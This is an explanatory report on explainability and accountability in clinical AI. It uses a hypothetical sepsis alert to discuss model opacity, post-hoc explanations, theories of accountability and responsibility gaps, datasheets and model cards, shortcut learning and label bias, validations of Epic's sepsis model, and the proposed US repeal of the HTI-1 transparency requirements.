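# Explainability and accountability in clinical AI: inputs, internal processing and outputs

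## What is a clinical AI system, and why is it hard to explain?

A clinical AI system is software that takes in data about a patient and returns an output meant to inform that patient's care, such as a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a drafted note. Most such systems now use machine learning, in which programmers write a procedure that extracts the rules for producing the output from past patients' records, rather than writing those rules themselves. The results are often accurate, but often nobody can explain in useful detail how the software arrived at them. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide such explanations. Their work matters in medicine partly because of accountability, the duty of clinicians, hospitals and developers to answer for their conduct to people who can question it and impose consequences.

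### A sepsis model, from training to alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics lowers the risk of death, so many hospitals use software to screen patients for early signs.

A hypothetical hospital, for example, installs such a model. The developer starts with the records of 200,000 past admissions, each containing several hundred facts and a yes-or-no label for whether the patient went on to develop sepsis. A training program uses these records to build a small decision tree, a chain of questions such as "is the heart rate above 110?" that separates the patients with sepsis from the others slightly better than guessing would. The program measures the remaining errors, builds a second tree to reduce them, and continues until it has several hundred trees. The result is a gradient-boosted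 tree model. Each tree slightly raises or lowers a patient's score, and the software rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. The model's parameters are the settings fixed by training, such as which question is at each branch and how much each branch changes the score. The developer has kept some patients' records out of training, and now validates the finished model by running it on them and checking how well its scores match the labels.

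*Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, published in January 2026, describes a model built from 218,715 hospital episodes. A specialist unit had confirmed sepsis at the time in 5.42% of them. The developers began with 2,829 variables, kept 230, trained the model on five-sevenths of the records and tested it on the rest. One of the most widely deployed sepsis models in the United States comes from the health-records company Epic. Its current version is a boosted-tree model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

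In the invented hospital, a woman of 67 is recovering on the surgical ward from a bowel operation. Every 15 minutes, as in Epic's product, the software takes her latest values from the electronic health record and runs them through the trees. At two in the morning her score is 18. By a quarter past three her heart rate has climbed, a new blood test has come back, and her score is 41, above the hospital's alert threshold of 30. A warning appears on the nurse's screen with a short list of the factors that contributed most to the score. The nurse calls the doctor on duty, who has to decide whether to start antibiotics.

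### Inputs, internal processing and outputs

Suppose the woman's daughter later asks the hospital to explain the alert. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, advise anyone answering such a request to first settle what needs explaining and why the person wants to know. They distinguish explaining how an algorithm trains a model from explaining how the finished model works overall or how it produced one particular output. Following the data through the sepsis model gives a similar division.

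The inputs are the training data, the labels and whatever the hospital has entered for the current patient. Labels can depend partly on what clinicians suspected. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them, a patient counts as having sepsis when organ function worsens around the time that staff take a body fluid culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody noticed is therefore labelled as not having sepsis. The current patient's entries matter just as much. On Epic's advice, the same team excluded scores from the first hour of care for anyone who had no blood count yet, because scores at that stage varied too much. The rule removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems in the study.

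The internal processing is the computation that turns the woman's heart rate, blood results and other values into the number 41.

The outputs are the score, the alert that follows when the score passes the threshold, and any text on the screen. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score on Epic's scale means a higher risk but is not an absolute probability, so a score of 41 does not mean a 41% chance of sepsis. People choose the threshold. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. With those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

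Whoever picks the threshold also chooses how many false alarms the staff must put up with. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospital stay, and about 24 when they counted by individual prediction. The number on display may also be a convention. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a system at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that warns of a drop in blood pressure during dialysis. Its operating threshold is 0.35511, which the designers rescaled to appear on the dashboard as 0.50. Part of the answer to the daughter's question may therefore be a decision about the cut-off that somebody made in a meeting, which studying the trees would not reveal.

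### Two kinds of opacity

"Black box" can refer to more than one kind of ignorance about a model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes two, using terms from the philosophical literature. A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot explain how its parameters arose from the training data, and inference opacity when they cannot explain why a given input led to a given output.

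Training opacity makes it hard to explain, for example, why the 212th tree in the sepsis model splits patients at a respiratory rate of 23 and not 22. The split depends on the errors left by the previous 211 trees, and those errors depend on the whole training set. Changing a few hundred records may alter the early trees, which alters everything built on them. Neural networks consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. Training adjusts these connections a little at a time as it works through the records, so the finished network can also depend on the order of the records.

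Inference opacity can exist even when every number is visible. An engineer could print each step of the calculation that produced 41. The printout would run through several hundred trees, and a reader who checked every line could confirm that the arithmetic was right and still not know what about this woman mattered. Hatherley and colleagues attribute the problem to size, since the model has more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. A person can easily read a tree of five questions but not one of a hundred thousand, even if no single question is any harder.

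Secrecy and a lack of technical knowledge can also prevent people from understanding a model. Epic's first sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which essentially multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Anyone with the coefficients and a little statistics can follow such a model. But this one was proprietary, and without the coefficients a hospital can follow its calculations no better than a neural network's. Publishing the coefficients would end the secrecy, and a short course would teach a doctor about regression, but neither would make a model of several hundred decision trees understandable.

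Beisbart (2026) observes that "opacity" can refer to the various difficulties people have with machine learning, or only to a more specific problem that helps to explain them. In the narrower sense, a model is opaque if experts cannot follow its route from input to output by inspecting it. This sense is more helpful when accountability is at stake, because a hospital that agreed to buy a secret model has something different to answer for than a hospital whose model no expert could have followed.

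### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to avoid inference opacity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its actual computation. Examples include a short regression or a points table that a nurse could fill in by hand. The calculation itself is the explanation of the model's output.

The other response is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained and which is usually an approximation. The list of contributing factors on the nurse's screen is an example called a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the score. For an X-ray or a skin photograph, the equivalent is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to mark the areas that most influenced the output. Critics argue that these approximations can mislead the people who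 rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's computation exactly.

The usual reason for not always choosing a simple model is accuracy. Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model, a regression and a set of boosted trees, on the same patients. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The regression scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four health systems. The boosted trees scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and did better at every site. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from giving up a readable model, because the company had changed more than the type of model. The new version also addressed earlier complaints about method, including the use of antibiotic orders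 as a predictor, and the hospitals had tuned it on their own past patients.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A partial dependence plot, for example, graphs how the predicted risk changes across all patients as one input, such as heart rate, increases. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the woman's score at a quarter past three. Age might be among the strongest influences on the model's scores in general but have nothing to do with her jump from 18 to 41, since she was 67 at both readings. Global explanations are most useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, and local ones to the doctor at the bedside. The coefficients of a short regression serve both purposes, but an opaque model needs a separate method for each kind of explanation, and each method can introduce its own errors.

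### Systems that write

The sepsis model is a predictive system, which means it returns a number or a category. A generative system returns new content. In medicine, that is mostly text from a large language model, a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of writing and composes its answer a fragment at a time. If the invented hospital added one, the doctor could type a question about the woman's fever and get back three paragraphs of advice.

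Those paragraphs have to be explained differently because they have no alert threshold to justify and no single score to attribute to a few dozen inputs. A language model can also make a new kind of error, a fluent statement that is false. Liu and colleagues, whose hospital also runs a generative tool to support doctors on dialysis rounds, argue that explainability for such systems is often better understood as traceability. They say each statement should, where feasible, link to a source the doctor can check, such as a dated laboratory result or a retrieved guideline, and the screen should distinguish what the software retrieved from what it composed. Their tool has been in use since April 2024 without a prospective clinical validation. A language model can also write out reasons for its advice when a doctor asks, but those reasons may or may not actually explain the advice.

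Both kinds of system are now common in the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. (About half of the hospitals answered the survey, and the analysts weighted the results to account for the rest.) Among hospitals that used predictive AI, roughly nine in ten had models that predicted risks for inpatients, while fewer than half had models that recommended treatments. Four in five got at least some of their models from their health record supplier, so the people accountable for care often had no part in building the models.

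In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Doctors mostly use AI for paperwork and reading. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of physicians used it to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

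That picture may understate AI's part in decisions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, tracks clinicians' use of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked questions outside their own specialty, where they are least able to spot a bad answer.

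The doctor on the surgical ward has a score, a list of factors and perhaps a few paragraphs of generated advice. If the woman dies, or is harmed by antibiotics she did not need, the doctor, the hospital and the developer may each have to account for what they did. The question is whether explanations of the system's inputs, internal processing and outputs can provide that account, or whether it has to come from evidence that the system works, records of how people used it, and someone who will answer for the decision to rely on it.

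## What does accountability require of an account?

Suppose the woman on the surgical ward did not have sepsis, and the antibiotics gave her a severe allergic reaction. Her daughter writes to the hospital, which sends her a printout of the factors that raised her mother's score. Whether the printout is a sufficient reply depends on what accountability means, and people use the word loosely. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, cites a survey that found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of those bills hardly used the word again and did not define it.

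### An actor, a forum and a duty to answer

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, separates two meanings of accountability. Accountability as a virtue is a quality of people and organisations that behave openly, fairly and responsively. Standards for such behaviour vary with role, period and political outlook, so two observers can study the same hospital and disagree about whether it is accountable. Accountability as a mechanism is a relation between an actor and a forum, and an observer can check whether it exists. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a professional body, a superior or a journalist.

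In the daughter's case, the hospital would first tell her what its staff did and why. She could then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was right, for example by asking why nobody looked for other causes of a fast heart rate. Judgement comes last, and although the daughter cannot punish the hospital, she can complain to a body that can. Bovens allows for this in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, since many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties and depend on others to act on their findings. He does insist that consequences be possible, since otherwise the hospital is only handing over information.

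Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. A hospital could publish every decision tree in its sepsis model without having to answer to anyone. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite because forums need information, but openness does not guarantee that any forum will examine that information. Discussions of AI often overlook this distinction. Mishra observes in a doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that some writers treat transparency as all that accountability requires.

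O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) object that defining accountability as an actor answering to a forum is too narrow, because accountability also grows out of looser, everyday dealings. They have a point, at least about hospital wards. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on studies of breast cancer screening and of meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Staff there made themselves accountable to each other as part of ordinary work, and people often explain an action before anyone asks, as when a nurse tells a doctor why she called. But the narrow definition is more useful to the daughter, because it sets out what she can demand and what is missing if the hospital stops replying.

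### Responsibility, good conduct and redress

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) divides responsibility into the three conceptions in its title. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. A doctor who misreads a blood result is answerable for a poor judgement, even if she cared enough about her patient. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, defends a unified account of responsibility. An inquiry into the woman's treatment can leave that dispute open, as long as it separates asking for someone's reasons from blaming them.

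Mishra turns Shoemaker's scheme into the stages of such an inquiry. Investigators first establish that the act was the doctor's own, which medical tribunals mostly take for granted. They ask her to justify it, then compare what she did and said with an independent standard of how she ought to have acted. They blame her only if she fell short and has no good excuse. Shoemaker uses "accountability" for the blaming alone. Bovens uses it for the whole process, which fits medicine better because most inquiries should end without blame.

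Mishra finds that people in debates about medical AI use "accountability" to mean fixing responsibility after a harm, promoting good conduct beforehand, or getting redress for those who were hurt. Fixing responsibility and promoting good conduct rely on the same standards. A doctor can follow a rule about when to trust a sepsis score, and a tribunal can later use that rule to judge her. Redress doesn't require such a rule. New Zealand and Sweden have no-fault schemes that compensate patients without first establishing negligence. Under such a scheme, the woman could be compensated without ever learning why anyone gave her the drug.

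### Explaining the alert and justifying the treatment

The hospital's printout attributes the jump in the score mainly to a faster heart rate and a new blood result. Even if that is entirely true, it explains the alert but does not show that the doctor was right to give antibiotics. Pain, bleeding and dehydration also raise the heart rate, and all are common after a bowel operation. To justify the treatment, the doctor would have to say what she found when she examined the patient, how often patients with such a score turn out to have sepsis, how dangerous waiting would have been, and whether she checked for allergies, hardly any of which is in the model.

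Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use two kinds of reason to distinguish explaining an act from justifying it. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They also imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair method of allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone can understand this method, but people who do will trust it less.

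They conclude that people subject to automated decisions need a right to justification, and that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to how an appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what actually led the trial judge to the decision. They allow an exception for extreme cases, such as bribery.

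Medicine has more ordinary exceptions. Suppose the woman did have sepsis, so antibiotics were right, but the doctor ordered them from her office without seeing the patient and then wrote in the notes that she had found a tender abdomen. There were good normative reasons for the treatment, but those conducting an inquiry would still need to know that the doctor never went to the bedside, because the next patient she treats that way may not have sepsis. This case shows why a forum needs both the explanation and the justification that Bovens's definition requires from the actor.

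The doctor, however, has to explain her own conduct. Whether she must also explain the model's computation depends on how much she relied on it. If she treated the woman because of what she found on examination, the score did little more than bring her to the ward. If she treated because the screen listed a raised lactate, a blood marker often associated with severe sepsis, as the main factor, it matters a great deal whether lactate really drove the score.

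### Why the model is not an actor

On Bovens's definition, an actor has obligations and can suffer consequences, so software cannot literally give an account of itself. Researchers often write as though it could. Procter and colleagues, for instance, say that AI systems must be capable of providing accounts of their behaviour. According to the *Moral Responsibility* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to judge a person morally responsible is to credit them with certain powers and capacities, and to see their behaviour as arising from the use of those powers. Philosophers disagree about which capacities count, but a model made of several hundred decision trees has none of the obvious candidates, such as the ability to recognise a reason and act on it.

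A hospital has no feelings or conscience either, but it counts as an actor because it has legal standing and money, and it acts through people who can apologise, pay damages and change how the wards run. If a regulator orders it to stop using the sepsis model, the hospital loses a tool and the developer loses a customer, but the model's trees lose nothing. A language model is a slightly harder case because a doctor can question it and get replies, which looks like the questioning stage of accountability. Still, the software has no duty to reply, and no tribunal can fine it or take away its licence to practise.

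"The system gives an account" must therefore mean that people give one with its help. Procter and colleagues take a similar view. They say that healthcare professionals draw on the system's account to account for their own actions, because the professionals' trustworthiness is at stake. Their work also suggests why a doctor cannot simply pass on the system's list of factors. People adapt an account to the listener and try again when they notice the listener hasn't followed, whereas a fixed list is the same for a consultant and a frightened daughter. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, likewise regard explainability as a tool for accountability and not a complete solution. They want developers, clinicians and the others involved to answer jointly, partly to keep these groups from blaming one another.

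### Could it be that nobody is answerable?

If the model cannot answer for what it does, and the people around it could not have known what it would do, perhaps no one can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes this argument. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. But the makers and operators of learning machines are in principle unable to predict how the machines will behave, so Matthias argued that we cannot hold them morally responsible or liable. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The sepsis model seems to fit this argument, since its developer could not have predicted that this woman would score 41 that night, and the doctor could not see why she did.

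Yet people can answer for a risk without being able to predict each outcome. A hospital can find out a model's false alarm rate before putting it into use. If the hospital accepts that rate, it can explain why, how it prepared its staff and whether it kept checking the results. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect.

Mishra divides the remaining gap into weak and strong versions. A weak gap exists when a patient is harmed even though everyone met the current standards. The standards may just be out of date, in which case the profession can write better ones. A strong gap exists when everyone met even the best possible standards, so nobody could have done anything differently. This already happens in medicine, for example when a patient dies from a known risk of the best available operation. Mishra concedes that standards written for opaque models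 might increase the number of harms for which nobody is responsible, even while total harms fall, or might concentrate such harms in certain groups of patients. But Mishra thinks it would be backwards to give up better results for patients to close the gap, and suggests no-fault compensation for those who lose out. Mishra also mentions a proposal that someone of high enough standing accept responsibility whether or not they caused the harm.

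Somebody can still owe the daughter an explanation of what happened even if nobody deserves blame, and compensation does not give her one. It is also a familiar problem that many people contribute to a bad result. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Decisions pass through committees, and members leave before anyone can see that a policy has failed. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with whoever is in charge, or work out what each person contributed, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. It can also hold every member responsible for everything, though Bovens thinks this is rarely fair. For the sepsis alert, it would make sense to start with the hospital as a body and then ask who chose the model, who set the threshold and who ordered the drug.

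The more practical danger may be that the wrong person is held accountable. In the United Kingdom, professional codes require doctors and nurses to account for their decisions, and their regulators can stop them from practising. Software developers also have codes of ethics, but the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, can do little more than expel a member who breaks its code. Writers on medical AI broadly agree that clinicians are responsible for choosing to use a system's output, but agree much less about whether technologists share that responsibility, and some companies say their products only give advice.

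IBM took that position on Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments. In 2017 the journalists Ross and Swetlitz reported that doctors with little or no training in cancer care at a hospital in Mongolia were following its suggestions almost every time. The software could not explain its scores. These doctors formally made the decisions, but they were badly placed to question the advice. The European Union's AI Act now puts more of the burden on developers. Bagave and colleagues explain that developers must manage risks, document high-risk systems and make human oversight possible.

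### What each forum wants to know

A hospital that has to answer for the sepsis alert will face several forums at once, which ask for different information, apply different criteria and can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. People also switch between the roles of actor and forum. The doctor is an actor when the patient questions her and a forum when she questions the hospital about the tool it gave her. The table applies this to the invented case. The "standard of care" in its last row is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician.

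| Forum | What it wants to know | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or family | Was it sepsis, what else could it have been, and why did the doctor act on the alert? | Doctor and hospital |
| Treating clinician | How far should I rely on this score for this patient, and could a bad entry have distorted it? | Hospital and developer |
| Hospital | Does the model work on our patients, and do staff use it as intended? | Developer and clinical staff |
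| Regulator | Is the product safe for its stated purpose, and did the professionals meet their code? | Developer, hospital and clinicians |
| Court | Did anyone fall below the standard of care, and did that cause the harm? | Whoever the patient sues |

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists eleven questions that a patient could reasonably ask about a diagnosis without knowing anything about machine learning. Only one directly requests an explanation of the AI's advice. Others ask what alternatives the doctor considered, why she followed the advice, how good the system is, whether it is racially biased, and whether its developer has a conflict of interest.

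Ploug and Holm see three common interests behind such questions. A patient facing a big decision wants to know how certain the diagnosis is. A surprised patient wants to know why the diagnosis is this disease and not the one she expected. A suspicious patient thinks something has gone wrong, and may need a way to contest the result, perhaps with a second opinion, more than she needs an explanation. Ploug and Holm argue that current explainability methods serve all three poorly. The methods mostly show which features affect the model's output, and seldom show why the output was one diagnosis rather than another. They also give a simplified account, which the doctor then simplifies again for the patient.

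Ploug and Holm go too far when they say that most widely used methods explain a system in general rather than the individual case, with LIME as the leading example. LIME fits a simple model around one particular prediction, as Babic and colleagues describe, and the list on the nurse's screen also concerns one patient at one moment. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even with a perfect list of the factors behind the 41, the daughter would not know why the doctor ruled out bleeding, or whether anyone had tested the model on patients like her mother. Ploug and Holm accept that explainability can often supply part of the answer. They want doctors to find out what is puzzling the patient before choosing what to explain.

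### Five tests for an account

The five tests below for judging an account of an AI-assisted decision are this report's own synthesis of these works. None of the works contains such a checklist.

1. The account is faithful. It matches what people did and, wherever they relied on the model's workings, what the model actually computed. A forum with a false account will judge conduct that never took place.
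2. The account bears on justification. It helps the forum decide whether the actor was right to rely on the output, or to ignore it. "Her heart rate went up" is relevant, but it needs evidence about what such a score means and what else the doctor knew.
3. The forum can check and contest the account. The daughter, or an expert acting for her, must be able to compare it with other evidence, ask further questions and argue that it is wrong.
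4. The account leads to an answerable person or body. For each decision that mattered, including the choice of threshold, it identifies someone who has a duty to reply. "The computer flagged it" fails this test.
5. Someone has recorded the account, and the evidence for it, well enough for consequences to follow. The record needs the score, the version of the model, the threshold, what the screen showed and what the doctor decided. Scores change through the night and the developer may update the model, so a hospital that tries to reconstruct the alert a year later could get a different number.

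A hospital can use different materials for different tests. A log of alerts may satisfy the fifth test without helping with the second, while a good validation study may do the reverse. The two sides in the debate are most likely to disagree about the first test. Those who think accountability needs explanation will say that nobody can give a faithful account of a decision that rested on an opaque model. Their opponents will say that the hospital only has to be truthful about what its people knew and did, including that they relied on a model they could not explain.

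## What would a developer have to disclose about the inputs?

The doctor on the surgical ward did not choose the sepsis model's training data and has probably never seen a description of them. If the daughter asks whether anyone tested the software on patients like her mother, the doctor has to ask the hospital, which has to ask the developer. The developer can answer without explaining the model's decision trees, because the answer depends on choices people made, such as which hospitals to take records from, what to count as sepsis and which facts to feed the model. People can explain and justify these choices, so the inputs are a natural place to start an account of the model.

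### Datasheets and model cards

Computer scientists have proposed two standard documents for recording such choices. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes the first, modelled on the sheets that describe an electronic component's characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet asks a dataset's creators why they made it, who is in it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses they advise against. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes the second, a short document that sets out a finished model's intended use, data and performance, preferably with separate results for groups such as women and older patients.

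The table shows what such documents might contain for the invented hospital's sepsis model, and what each entry would let a forum check.

| Entry | Invented example | What a forum can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200,000 adult admissions to four city hospitals | Were there enough patients like this one? |
| Collection | Routine records; stays under 24 hours left out | Who is missing, and does that matter here? |
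| Label | Worsening organ function, a culture and antibiotics | Does the model predict the disease, or the staff's response to it? |
| Variables | Vital signs, blood results, diagnoses, drug orders | Could the clinicians' own suspicions raise the score? |
| Intended use | Adults on general wards, after the first blood count | Did the hospital use the model within its scope? |
| Validation | Two outside hospitals, with results by age and sex | Did anyone independent test it, and on whom? |

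Neither document covers the individual patient's data. A card might include a warning that the score is unreliable before the first blood count, but only the hospital's records can show whether the woman's count had arrived by a quarter past three. If a nurse typed a heart rate of 140 instead of 104, no card would reveal the error. The hospital is therefore responsible for part of the disclosure about inputs, and needs a log of the values the model received, when they arrived and which were missing.

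### Where the X-rays came from

Some well-known failures of medical AI show how much a plain description of the data can reveal. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could therefore score well just by identifying which hospital an image came from. A network trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place on the film to show left and right.

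The researchers then ranked the pooled images only by the pneumonia rate at the hospital they came from. This ranking scored 0.86 on the measure used for the sepsis models, where guessing scores 0.5. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.82 on images from Indiana University. A pattern that predicts the label without reflecting the disease, like the hospital marker, is called a shortcut. A careful buyer would have seen the risk of this shortcut if a datasheet had included two lines giving each hospital's pneumonia rate.

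The same problem returned in 2020, when many teams took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such systems for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. They had relied partly on printed text and on how the patients were positioned. A review by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reported that some other teams had compared adults who had COVID-19 with a pneumonia collection made up of children aged one to five. A network trained on those images may only have learned to tell adults from children.

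Later work suggests that shortcuts are hard to remove. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance at both (0.73 for beer, 0.63 for beans), presumably because the images carry traces of who the patients were and where they were scanned. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove shortcuts based on race, sex and age from imaging models. Their corrections narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but often stopped working at new hospitals. A developer who reports correcting a shortcut should therefore also report where the correction was tested.

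### What the label measured

A dataset can cover the right patients but use a label that measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that US hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its label was the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients tend to have less access to care even when they are insured, so their care cost less and the software underestimated their needs, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) to federal health officials. Although the software did not use race as an input, Black patients at the score that led to automatic referral had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

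The team had the data to train models on other labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 27% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. An entry reading "label: total cost of care" would therefore have been enough to expose the problem to a reader who asked why some sick people had low costs.

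A label can also be accurate and still lead to unfair treatment. The California letter describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. The clinics double-booked patients from poor and marginalised groups more often. These patients may really have missed more appointments, because they lacked transport or time off work, but double-booking them made their care worse. To judge this model, a forum would need to know how the hospital used the prediction as well as what the label recorded.

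### What the sepsis model already knew

Epic built its first sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported that it ranked patients correctly between 76% and 83% of the time. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They compared the scores the model calculated before the onset of sepsis with what happened to the patients.

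The model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time. With the alert threshold set at 6, within Epic's recommended range, it would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was right. An early warning is meant to help patients whom clinicians have not treated in time, but the model caught only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all those with sepsis. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital would do before using the model.

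The list of variables helps to explain the poor result. The first model's predictors included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan to test whether the model could identify sepsis before clinicians did. Using scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have depended on the actions of the clinicians it was meant to warn.

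These figures describe Epic's old regression model. The company overhauled it in 2022, and the boosted trees it now uses perform better. A hospital choosing any sepsis model today should still ask how well it performs before the first culture or antibiotic order. The same question matters to the doctor's justification in the case of the woman on the surgical ward. If a colleague's order for a culture had raised her score, the alert would have partly reflected that colleague's suspicion, and the doctor might have mistaken it for independent evidence.

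### The federal label and its removal

For a short time, the United States required many developers to disclose this kind of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in January 2024, required developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users, from January 2025, 31 "source attributes" for the tool. This set of attributes is often called a model card or nutrition label. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how well it had performed in validation, and how the developer would monitor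 it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The information was for the software's users, so the daughter would still have had to ask the hospital for it.

In December 2025 the agency, then calling itself ASTP/ONC, proposed a second rule, HTI-5, to abolish both requirements. It cited an executive order on removing barriers to American AI, but also gave its own reasons. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one, or that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on local data. It had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing more sensitive sepsis models, but now believed these savings were not occurring. It also accepted developers' complaints that the burden of the existing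 rule held back innovation and that the rule did not apply to other technology companies selling similar AI.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, answered these points in the letter of February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in commercial algorithms. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and generally could not see how it had been built because that information was proprietary. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. He argued that the agency should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. He added that federal law requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or disability, which is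 harder without a list of inputs.

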